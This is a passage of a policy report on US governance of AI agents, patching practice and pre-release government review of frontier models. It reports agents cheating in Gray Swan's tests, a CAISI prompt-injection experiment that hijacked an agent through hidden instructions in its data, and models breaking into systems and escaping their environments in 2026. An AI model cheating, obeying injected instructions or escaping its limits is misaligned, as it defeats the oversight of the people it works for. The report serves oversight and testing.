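To stop an agent, the agency has to cancel its credentials, end the jobs it is running, clear its queued actions and stop any other agents it has started. Closing its window is not enough. If the claims agent is working through a backlog at 20 claims a minute and its official needs an hour to find the right engineer, the agent will process another 1,200 claims in that time.

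Stopping the agent will also interrupt the service unless employees can take over. The agency should practice the whole procedure, including the switch to manual work. An auditor can watch a drill and measure the time between the stop order and the agent's last action, then check whether employees can still reach the files and know how to decide a claim.

A stop order may also come from outside the agency. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to be able to halt a model, end users' access and suspend risky accounts. Ignoring an emergency shutdown order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day. If the claims agent ran on the affected model, it could stop through no fault of the agency, which makes a manual fallback even more important.

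O'Grady (2026) objects in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* that mandatory switches would threaten critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the government promoted in the 1990s, with a built-in way for officials to unlock conversations. The comparison is partly apt for a switch at a developer, because an attacker who gained control of it could cut off thousands of customers. It is much weaker for an agency canceling its own agent's credentials, since the agency can already cancel any employee's account. But an attacker could still use the agency's switch to halt benefit work, so the agency should limit who can use it and record each use.

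### Writing the duties into contracts

Contracts are the last step because they bind suppliers to the other six, but an agency has to negotiate them before it turns on any AI agent. Otherwise, a supplier may refuse to hand over logs after a failure, or charge extra for them.

The contract for the claims agent should give the agency the logs, forbid the supplier from using claimants' data for other purposes, and set a deadline for reporting security problems. It should also require the supplier to give notice before changing the model or adding an agent to a product the agency already uses. Without that notice, the agency could unknowingly run a model it hasn't tested.

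An auditor would check a sample of contracts for these terms and then ask when the agency last used them, because an agency that has never requested a log doesn't know whether the supplier can produce one.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Gottheimer and Lawler's September bill would turn much of this sequence into national standards. Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office calls it the Stop Rogue AI Act, and so does Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). A Palo Alto Networks executive quoted in the office's release calls the same bill the "AI Agent Standardization and Security Act," which may be an earlier title that the company didn't update. The sponsor's name is the better one to use. Axios expected the bill to be introduced on 3 September, but Gottheimer's office dates the introduction to 9 September.

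NIST would have the most work. Within a year of the bill becoming law, it would have to publish standards, guidelines and best practices for finding, verifying and controlling agents. These would cover how to keep a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents," as Axios quotes it, and how to evaluate agents' security and reliability. They would also cover how to monitor agents in real time, including for prompt injection and data theft, and how to keep logs that nobody can alter. Organizations would need more than the vendor's word to verify who built and operates each agent.

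CISA and NIST would add the standards to existing federal guidance, and CISA would work to ensure that civilian agencies apply them in their security programs. Agencies would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy AI agents. The standards would be voluntary for most private organizations, but companies bidding for new federal contracts would be expected to meet them. A supplier with a long existing contract might therefore not face the requirements until renewal.

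The bill's published descriptions leave two gaps. As described, the bill would give people "the final say" over an agent's access and actions, and let organizations allow, deny or revoke them at any time, but it would not require a person to approve the denial of a claim before the claimant receives it. The second gap is the Pentagon, because CISA's duty covers civilian agencies, while the largest reported group of government agents is on military networks.

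The September bill could serve as the detailed version of the November safeguards, but no public evidence connects the two texts. If Congress passed both, it would need to define an agent the same way in each. Otherwise an agency might have to list a program under one law but not under the other. Under a separate Warner proposal, the Federal Trade Commission would create independent bodies to vet agent vendors. Vetting could help agencies choose a supplier, but it can't show whether the benefits agency gave the agent too much access.

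### Rules already in force

Two OMB memoranda from April 2025 already govern how agencies use and buy AI. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them, train the people who oversee them and give those affected a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to make their systems comply or stop using any system that did not, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

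The claims agent would almost certainly count as high-impact, since it helps decide who receives benefits. An agency could more easily treat an agent that maintains its servers as ordinary office software, even though a mistake by that agent could delete a database and stop every payment.

| Step | OMB memoranda | Stop Rogue AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| List | Yearly inventory of AI uses | Continuous inventory of every agent |
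| Identity and responsible person | Accountability for high-impact uses, no separate identity for each agent | Verified builder and operator |
| Permissions | No detailed limits for agents | Power to allow or deny access and actions |
| Logs and monitoring | Monitoring of high-impact uses | Real-time monitoring and protected logs |
| Human approval | Human oversight of high-impact uses | No stated duty to approve actions in advance |
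| Stop | Fail-safe for high-impact uses, where practicable | Power to revoke access at any time |
| Contracts | Terms on data, testing and new AI features | Safeguards in federal purchases |

The bill would add most to the inventory and to agents' identities, but it would not replace the memoranda, which are stronger on human oversight, at least for an agent like the one handling claims.

NIST had also begun work on agents before the bill. In January 2026, CAISI asked the public how to secure them, and in February it announced an initiative on agent standards. Also in February, another NIST center published a concept paper on how to identify agents and authorize their actions. NIST has also been adapting its catalog of security controls to AI, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. With this work already under way, the task could take less than the year that the bill allows, although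 the concept paper is not binding.

The executive branch could require much of this sequence without a new law. A 2022 CISA directive already requires civilian agencies to search their networks for connected devices every seven days. CISA could propose a similar rule for AI agents, and OMB could amend its memoranda to require a named official and a tested stop procedure for each agent. A later administration could withdraw these rules just as easily, which is the main practical argument for putting them in a statute.

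### What tests of agents can show

Gray Swan, a security startup, tracks how often agents cheat in its own tests. In December 2026, the rate ranged from 0.8 to 62.8 percent of runs, depending on the model.

The range is wide enough to matter when an agency chooses a model. It also strengthens the case for requiring notice of model changes, since a different model might cheat far more often.

Neither figure predicts how often the claims agent would break a rule. It may do so less often than in the tests, because test designers usually pick situations that encourage cheating and most benefit claims are probably more routine. It could also do so more often if the agency has weaker safeguards than the test environment or if claimants try to fool the agent. The agent could also make mistakes without breaking any rule, such as misreading a pay slip.

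An average can hide a serious weakness too. Suppose a test has 25 scenarios with the same number of runs in each. A model that cheated in 20 percent of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have an overall cheating rate of 0.8 percent. If an agency's work resembled that one scenario, its agent would cheat far more often than the average.

The agency therefore needs its own trial with old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. Even a clean trial has limits. Suppose the agent breaks no rules in 300 independent runs. If its true rate were 1 percent, the chance of such a clean result would be

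$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

So the trial is reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1 percent, but 1 percent of 10,000 claims a month is still 100. Reaching the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

A fixed set of tests also becomes less useful as attackers adapt. In January 2025, CAISI's predecessor tried to hijack an agent built on an Anthropic model by hiding instructions in the agent's data. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time, and a new one designed for that model succeeded 81 percent of the time. Newer models may resist those attacks, but an agency that reuses last year's test will learn little about whether its agent can withstand new ones.

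Audits and drills can show whether the responsible official reads the alerts and whether employees know how to take over, which tests can't. An agency could buy the model with the best test score and still suffer a serious failure because nobody had removed an old account.

### Cost, delay and the influence of vendors

The safeguards will cost money and slow automation somewhat. The benefits agency has to pay the three or four employees who check denials, as well as the engineers who maintain permissions and logs. If an agent saves less than the safeguards cost, the agency shouldn't deploy it for this work. But applying the same rules to every agent would be wasteful. An agent that drafts meeting notes needs an entry in the list and a narrow account, but has little need for a weekly stop drill.

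Writing standards also costs money. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a House proposal from June 2026 to authorize $100 million a year for CAISI. The proposal was only a draft, and the money would cover much more than agents. If Congress gives NIST the new duties without extra funds, the standards will probably arrive late or displace other work.

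Delay is a stronger objection than cost. In June, industry testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described the move to autonomous agents as "the most critical structural shift observed over the last year." A standard due a year after enactment could cover agents that agencies no longer use. NIST can reduce this risk by specifying results, such as "the agency can trace every action to an agent and a person," and letting agencies choose the products. Meanwhile, agencies can take steps that need no new standard, such as the benefits agency removing the claims agent's access to the payment system.

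Vendors have an interest in the result. Three technology companies endorsed the Stop Rogue AI Act in Gottheimer's release, and each praised a part related to its own business. Infoblox sells services for the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones. It welcomed standards that build on this system for finding agents. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, stressed verifiable identity. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, praised continuous monitoring.

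These companies may still be right, because the domain name system is open, works worldwide and already links names to the organizations behind them. But it can't be used to find an agent that never registered a name, so a standard built mainly around it would miss some of the agents that most need finding. NIST needs the vendors' technical knowledge, but it could ask them to prove that a method works before adopting it. It could require two products from unrelated companies to work together, and it could publish how many hidden agents each found on a test network.

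## How to patch software quickly without causing outages

AI tools now find software flaws faster than organizations can fix them. Organizations need to install patches quickly because unpatched systems are open to attack, but a patch installed in a hurry may break those systems. Under the November proposal, CISA would coordinate more closely with technology providers, but the companies that write patches and the organizations that install them do most of the practical work.

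### The number of flaws

The public catalog of known software flaws, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gained about 100,000 entries between January and mid-November 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 as of 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. Google's monthly count of new flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to *Google* (Greig, 2026).

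Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search code for flaws. Anthropic's flaw-finding program, Glasswing, had produced 442 entries by 9 November, about 0.5 percent of the year's total. The rest came from many researchers and companies, so CISA couldn't manage the flow through agreements with a few AI developers.

Attackers use a small share of these flaws, which VulnCheck puts at about 1.4 percent and considers stable. A stable share of a doubled total means twice as many attacked flaws, roughly 1,400 in 2026 against 670 in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) uses a much narrower count that has also risen, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Greig. Flaws that AI discovers don't seem to attract more attacks than others.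 In July, VulnCheck put their exploited share at about 1 percent (Poireault, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, 2026), though attackers had had little time to use the newest ones.

Delaying a patch is dangerous partly because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, find the flaw from the lines that changed and attack anyone still running the old version. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, told Greig that attackers may find it easier to use AI for this comparison than to look for unknown flaws. Organizations are also getting slower at patching. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites Verizon's finding that organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time for a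 full fix rose to 43 days.

### Ranking the flaws

Many organizations decide what to patch first by using a severity score, which rates how much damage a flaw could do. The score doesn't show whether anyone is using the flaw or whether an attacker can reach the machine. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends ranking flaws by evidence of exploitation, exposure and the effect on the business. A hospital should therefore fix a moderately severe flaw that attackers are using against its public sign-in page before a very severe one on a laboratory computer with no network connection.

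Ranking also helps prevent outages. If a team treats 20 patches a month as urgent instead of 500, it can test those 20 properly and install the others on a normal schedule.

### Testing and releasing in stages

CISA, the FBI and Australia's cyber agency (ACSC) set out the next steps for software makers in *Safe Software Deployment* (2024). Engineers first test the patch on systems that closely resemble customers' systems, with the same variety of hardware, settings and connection speeds. The maker's employees then use it. Next, the maker releases it to a small group of customers or servers, which engineers call a canary release, and widens the release only if that group has no trouble.

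In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Windows customers without releasing it in these stages. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many had to be repaired by hand. If CrowdStrike had started with a few thousand machines, it would probably have seen the fault within minutes.

Customers can help prevent outages by choosing which systems get a patch first. NIST's guidance on secure software suggests that makers let customers mark some systems as critical and others as safe for early updates, and build in a wait for feedback between stages. A bank might patch the computers in a training room on Monday and its payment servers on Wednesday. The early systems still have to resemble the later ones, because training computers that never process a payment won't reveal that the patch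 breaks payments.

### Watching, rolling back and isolating

A staged release is only useful if someone is watching for errors and can stop it. CISA, the FBI and ACSC recommend setting acceptable error rates in advance, with automatic alerts and an emergency stop. Setting the rates in advance matters because an engineer under pressure can explain away almost any rise in errors.

If the patch fails, the team restores the last version that worked. This can fail when the patch has changed how a database stores its records, because the old program may be unable to read the new ones. The team should practice the rollback and check that it loses no data. Rolling back a security patch also restores the original flaw, so the team may need to isolate the machine until a corrected patch arrives.

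Isolation means cutting the connections an attacker would need, for example by taking a machine off the internet or letting only two named computers connect to it. It is the main option for equipment that nobody can patch, perhaps because its maker has gone out of business or because stopping it would interrupt the water supply.

The attacks on water systems in the summer of 2026 show how much isolation can matter. *After Attacks in Jersey, Gottheimer Announces Bipartisan Federal Actions* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) describes hackers finding pumps and treatment equipment connected directly to the internet, logging in and locking out the operators. Gottheimer said that CISA had found critical flaws in more than one in ten water systems, and that over 80 percent of those flaws included software problems discovered before 2017. These utilities have had years to install the patches,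 so faster releases would do little for them. Park Ridge, the New Jersey town where he spoke, runs its water controls on a closed system. The drawback is that an operator may have to drive to a pump to adjust it.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an organization installs 1,000 patches in a year and each has a 0.5 percent chance of causing an outage. It should expect

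$$1{,}000 \times 0.005 = 5$$

outages. If a staged release catches 80 percent of the faults before they spread, one outage remains. That is an average, and the chance of at least one outage is still about 63 percent. The faults that the organization catches also do some harm, because they disrupt the small group that received the patch first.

More patches and less careful testing can use up most of this benefit:

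| Patches per year | Share of faults caught | Expected outages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 1 |
| 2,000 | 80% | 2 |
| 2,000 | 60% | 4 |

A larger first group of machines can reveal more faults in a patch. If a fault crashes one machine in 1,000, a first group of 500 machines has about a 39 percent chance of showing it, and a group of 3,000 has about a 95 percent chance. Even a large group won't reveal a fault that appears only months later.

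A staged release also takes time, during which attackers can use the flaw. The delay is worthwhile when

$$p \times c \times H_o > r \times d \times H_b$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the patch causes an outage, $c$ is the share of faults that staging catches, and $H_o$ is the harm from an outage. On the other side, $r$ is the daily chance of a break-in through the flaw, $d$ is the number of days that staging adds, and $H_b$ is the harm from a break-in.

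Using the figures above, and assuming a two-day delay and that a break-in would be as harmful as an outage, staging is worthwhile if the daily chance of a break-in is below 0.2 percent. If a break-in would be ten times as harmful, the limit falls to 0.02 percent. The risk from an unexploited flaw on an internal machine will usually be below both limits. The risk from a flaw on a public server that attackers are exploiting automatically could be far above them, and in that case the organization should shorten the stages to hours or isolate the server while it tests the patch.

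### What CISA and technology providers could do together

DiMolfetta's report gives the November provision's aim as "stronger coordination between CISA and technology providers" but doesn't list any duties. The steps of safe patching suggest which duties could be useful.

A provider could tell CISA when it plans to release a patch for a widely used service, which systems the patch affects and how to reverse it. CISA could tell providers which flaws attackers are using. Providers could then release the fixes for those flaws separately from new features, so that customers don't have to accept unrelated changes to get an urgent fix. Large providers could also avoid releasing risky patches on the same day. None of this requires giving CISA the technical details of unfixed flaws, which would make its files more attractive to thieves.

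During an outage, the provider could tell CISA within an hour or two what had changed, whether it suspected an attack and whether other customers should stop installing the same patch. CISA could pass the warning to agencies and infrastructure operators. If a CISA directive required the faulty patch, CISA could suspend the deadline that day.

The two sides would also need a working way to reach each other. CISA, FBI and ACSC advise software makers to choose communication channels in advance and keep customers' contact details current. During Microsoft's November outage, an emergency plan that relied on Exchange email would have failed too. A phone list and a quarterly drill would cost very little.

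### The three-day deadline

CISA already tells civilian agencies how quickly to patch. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive issued on 10 June, bases the deadline on four questions:

- Can people outside the agency reach the machine?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

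If a flaw meets all four conditions, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether someone has already broken in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives deadlines of 3 to 60 days for other flaws, though the least urgent can wait until the machine's next major upgrade. The full table of deadlines is in the directive on CISA's website. An analyst quoted in TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs* compared the three days with a 14-day deadline under the previous directive.

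The deadlines apply from 7 December 2026, so no agency had to meet them during the November outages. FedRAMP (2026), the federal program that approves cloud services for government use, set the same date for cloud providers to adopt matching rules.

The directive should reduce hurried patching overall, despite its short deadline. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1 percent of flaws had to be patched within three days, and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. But this is one agency, and Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them, CyberScoop reported. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said CISA had discussed the new deadlines with a few agencies beforehand.

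The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic." It points out that they assume a patch exists, and that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. The earlier directive made agencies report their progress but didn't penalize late ones, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. If CISA enforces this directive the same way, agencies have little reason to fear missing a deadline.

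The more serious gap for preventing outages is in how agencies install the patches. The key actions listed in CISA's announcement (2026) include ranking flaws and tagging exposed machines, but not testing patches or releasing them in stages. CISA's accompanying guidance leaves little time for either, because it recommends applying critical patches within 2 to 24 hours of a flaw's listing, after staff have saved evidence that a restart would erase. An agency with 200 affected servers could still patch two in the morning, 20 by mid-afternoon and the rest overnight.

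Under the directive, the deadline for patching a machine depends partly on whether it is exposed to the internet, so disconnecting it can lengthen the deadline. An agency that doubts a patch could isolate the machine on the first day and test for longer, if the public can manage without the service.

### Reporting and information-sharing law

The law on reporting cyber incidents gives CISA little help with failed patches. Congress created a 72-hour reporting duty in 2022, but it takes effect only through a final CISA rule, which the agency postponed in 2025 to May 2026. The Federal Register, the government's daily record of regulations, will show whether that rule is in force. Even if it is, the duty covers cyber incidents, so a company that broke its own service with an authorized patch would probably not have to report the outage.

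Voluntary sharing depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they exchange information about threats. Congress extended it in February 2026, but only through the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Unless Congress has extended it again, companies have been sharing warnings without that protection since October. The think tank CNAS (2026) argued in March that AI companies now hold information that defenders need, which makes this an especially bad time for uncertainty about the law.

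Renewing the law would help with security patches, which arguably count as the "defensive measures" it covers, but would help less with a warning about an incompatible router. If Congress wants providers to share information about all kinds of outages, or to coordinate release dates with competitors, it should explicitly extend the protection to those exchanges.

### Whether CISA has the capacity

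Gottheimer said in August that CISA had lost almost a third of its workforce and $134 million of its budget since President Trump took office, and that the administration planned to cut another $700 million and 860 staff. He is a critic of the administration, but his workforce figure is consistent with a loss of about 1,000 workers from a staff of about 3,300 at the start of 2025. That would leave about 2,300 people, and CISA would lose more than a third of them if all 860 cuts fell on filled jobs.

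Members of both parties are concerned about the cuts. In May, Rep. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, joined Walkinshaw in urging Congress to restore and expand CISA's capabilities, MeriTalk reported. States and cities have also lost support. *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Sen. Mark Warner's attempt to restore federal funding for a center that shares warnings with them.

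CISA also lacks a permanent director, and Andersen and Butera are both serving in acting roles. In November, President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, according to a headline beside DiMolfetta's article about the review board. An acting director can sign a directive, as Andersen has, but may find it harder to get long-term commitments from companies that expect a successor within months.

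CISA's existing work is growing. It publishes answers to three of the directive's four questions for every flaw in the CVE catalog. If an analyst needed ten minutes for each flaw Google counted in August, that month's work would take about 1,800 hours, or the full-time work of 12 people. Software can do much of this, so CISA can probably keep ranking flaws with its present staff. Answering calls from providers at 3 a.m. and judging whether to suspend a deadline are harder to automate. Congress would be unwise to add those duties without paying for the people to do them.

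### The infrastructure bills

Gottheimer's AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced on 21 September, would authorize $100 million from 2027 to 2031 for a CISA pilot program. Utilities and other infrastructure operators would get free access to frontier AI models, plus technical help finding and fixing flaws. Small, rural, nonprofit and publicly owned operators would have priority, according to *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026). Congress would still have to fund the program in a separate spending bill.

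The sum is small for the number of possible applicants. The United States has about 150,000 public water systems, so an equal split would give each about $133 a year. At $50,000 each, the program could help 2,000 operators. The technical help may be more useful than the AI models, since a utility that hasn't installed a patch from 2016 needs help fixing known flaws more than it needs help finding new ones.

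The Cyber Resilience for Critical Infrastructure Act deals more directly with that problem. Rep. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, announced it with Gottheimer on 23 November. According to his release, which Targeted News Service carried, the bill would help utilities, hospitals and water systems patch faster and "wall off systems that can't be patched quickly." Combining the two is sensible because a hospital wouldn't have to choose between a risky patch and an exposed machine.

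The Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country’s Cybersecurity Plans* (2026) says his bill would give CISA nine months to update the security plans for all 16 critical infrastructure sectors and require it to revise them every two years after that. Some plans are more than a decade old. Nextgov/FCW's *Warner proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* (2026) links the bill to fears that AI will help people find and exploit flaws faster. A current plan could settle whom a utility calls and which services it restores first, but even an excellent plan may not keep a company from installing a bad patch.

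The table estimates what each measure would have done in November if it had already been in force.

| Measure | Likely effect on the November outages |
|---|---|
| CISA coordination proposal | Faster warnings and explanations, little direct prevention |
| BOD 26-04 | None on NSANet, because the directive excludes national security systems, and little elsewhere |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Almost none, because it favors small infrastructure operators |
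| Cyber Resilience for Critical Infrastructure Act | Almost none, because no utility, hospital or water system was among the nine organizations |
| Warner's sector plans | Perhaps a quicker recovery in aviation and banking |

The coordination proposal would have helped most, mainly by reducing confusion. Clayton did not rule out attacks until 17 November, five days after Microsoft's email failed. With a working arrangement, CISA might have published by the second day what each provider knew.

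The release steps themselves could have prevented more of the November outages, because they work for any change to a system, and most of those outages had stated causes other than a security patch. Microsoft might have caught its newer network bug by trying the change on a small part of its network first. At the FAA's site in Arkansas, a new device failed to join the network, and the technician forced the installation through. A rule to stop and restore the old equipment after any such failure would have ended the installation before then.

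## How a government review before release would work

In a pre-deployment review, government testers examine an AI model before its developer releases it, whereas investigations, agent rules and careful patching deal with software that people already use. Major American developers already submit models voluntarily, and Gottheimer wants the law to require them to.

### What Gottheimer asked for

In November 2026, Gottheimer called for mandatory government review of powerful AI models before release. He had argued against voluntary schemes for much of the year. On 20 March, he criticized a White House plan that would block state AI laws without replacing them with strong enough federal rules. He said in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026) that "Voluntary standards won't do the trick."

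On 2 June, Rep. Josh Gottheimer complained that the White House order "lacks real teeth" and demanded that developers share dangerous models before release. "While this process can't be bureaucratic, it shouldn't be optional," he said, according to his office.

By 4 August, Rep. Josh Gottheimer could also cite the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models. In his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), he asked for "clear, mandatory rules of the road," especially for national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity.

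In November he called for review, which goes further than sharing because a reviewer has to examine the model and reach a conclusion. Congress would have to choose an agency to do the work, define "powerful" and decide what would happen to a model that failed, because he did not address these points in his statements from March to August.

### The voluntary system he wants to replace

An order that President Biden signed in 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposes such rules, recalled that Trump had called the requirement one of Biden's most "radical practices." It complained in May 2026 that his administration was building something similar and "arguably more intrusive."

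For a few weeks, the administration seemed to be considering government approval. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that companies might release risky models only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug," according to the advocacy group Encode. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a drug off the market until its maker shows that it works and is safe enough. PBS News' *Trump signs executive order* reports that Trump canceled a signing event on 21 May because he disliked the draft order. He signed a version without ceremony on 2 June.

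The order gave the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can hack. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, the NSA director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners," the selected organizations that get it early. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that this access comes with protections for the developer's intellectual property.

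Every step depends on the developer's consent. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out using the order to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement. The May draft had a similar clause despite talk of an FDA for AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Officials therefore can't create the scheme Gottheimer wants by interpreting the order broadly.

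Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form" but says it creates significant machinery. That reading is fair, and it is good news for Gottheimer because a statute could make the same benchmark and 30-day window compulsory. But outsiders can't easily judge how well the machinery works. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, by Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), gave 1 August as the deadline for the voluntary framework. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking Trump to publish it.

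CAISI's testing agreements, which predate the order, let the center evaluate major developers' models before release, with a focus on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons. The order's benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking might fall outside the order's definition. CAISI could still test that model if the developer agreed.

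The newest part of the system is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to measure the companies against.

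An audit also differs from a test of a model. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its safety procedures, but the model can still be dangerous if the procedures were poor.

### Choosing which models to cover

Lawmakers often define a frontier model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Biden's order set the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, and California's frontier AI law uses the same number. About 100,000 of the AI chips common in 2024 could perform that many operations in a month. The measure is attractive because a developer can calculate it in advance and an inspector can check it against records of chips and electricity.

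A training-compute threshold of $10^{26}$ operations no longer identifies the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released that year. Some of those models advanced the frontier. A law with that threshold would not have covered them, even though Anthropic's models are among those lawmakers worry about most. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high, so an agency that relied on them could also misjudge which models the law covered.

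Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. If that continues, a model that needs $10^{26}$ operations today could be matched $t$ years later with

$$C(t) = \frac{10^{26}}{6^t}$$

operations. That is about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ after one year and $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ after two. Lowering the line to $10^{25}$, as the European Union has done, would therefore keep such a model covered for only about 15 months. Lowering it every year would eventually bring in small companies and university laboratories whose models are nowhere near the frontier.

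A spending threshold has the same weakness. If each chip costs $2 an hour, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations costs about $140 million. The AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million in computing resources would then equal about $7 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Some of the models Kaplan described could fall below that too, depending on whether the law counted failed experiments and earlier versions.

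| Trigger | Advantage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Known before training ends | Misses efficient models |
| Spending or revenue | Spares small companies | Misses cheap models and new developers |
| Score on a danger test | Measures what lawmakers care about | Somebody has to test the model first |
| Developer's past models | Simple and hard to avoid | Misses a newcomer's first dangerous model |

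A danger test is the best measure, but using it alone is circular, because nobody knows whether the law covers a model until someone has tested it. Congress could solve this by combining triggers. Any company that had already built a covered model would submit each new model for a few days of screening, and so would any other developer that exceeded a fairly low compute limit. Only models that scored high on the danger tests would go on to a full review.

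European law presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is risky, though the developer can contest this. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. An American agency with that power could have covered an efficient model from Anthropic without waiting for Congress to change the threshold in the law.

### Submitting and testing a model

The timetable below is an illustration that fits a mandatory review into the June order's 30 days.

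| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer submits the model, its own test results and its planned safeguards |
| 1–3 | Testers screen the model to see whether it needs a full review |
| 4–20 | Testers measure its dangerous abilities and try to get around its safeguards |
| 21–25 | The developer checks the findings for errors and can strengthen the safeguards |
| 26–30 | The agency clears the model, sets conditions or holds it back |

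The developer should give testers both the version the public will use and a version without the refusals. The public version may refuse to write a computer virus, so testing it alone may not show whether the model could write one. Testers also need the tools that customers will be able to connect to the model. Like a review board's investigators, they can work at the company without taking a copy of the model's weights.

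Reviewers also need to be able to explain their conclusions. In November, the outside evaluator METR published a report, commissioned by Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, because rivals might copy the techniques. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see. In a mandatory review, the agency should decide what to redact after hearing the company's objections.

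To measure hacking ability, testers can put a model in an isolated copy of a company's network and see how far it gets without help. For bioweapons, they can give untrained people planning problems and compare those who use the model with those who don't. Specialists would have to grade the answers, and the problems should stop well short of making anything dangerous. After the summer's escapes, testers should also check whether the model tries to get past the limits on its own environment.

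A high score doesn't always justify keeping a model from everyone. The ability to find flaws in a hospital's software is useful to the hospital as well as to an extortionist. If a model is good at hacking, the reviewers should ask whether defenders can use it first and how long they need. A recipe for a pathogen helps defenders much less, so a strict limit makes more sense for a model that can provide one.

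### Deciding whether a model can be released

Under the June order, the NSA director decides which models are covered. The NSA has skilled hackers and secure computers, but it also breaks into foreign networks, so it has an interest in getting early access to capable models and keeping their methods secret. CAISI knows the developers and has no such mission, but it has little authority. The Department of Energy runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, which have long experience with classified testing. All three could test models, as long as Congress makes one official responsible for the decision. If each agency had a veto, a developer could spend months satisfying one after another.

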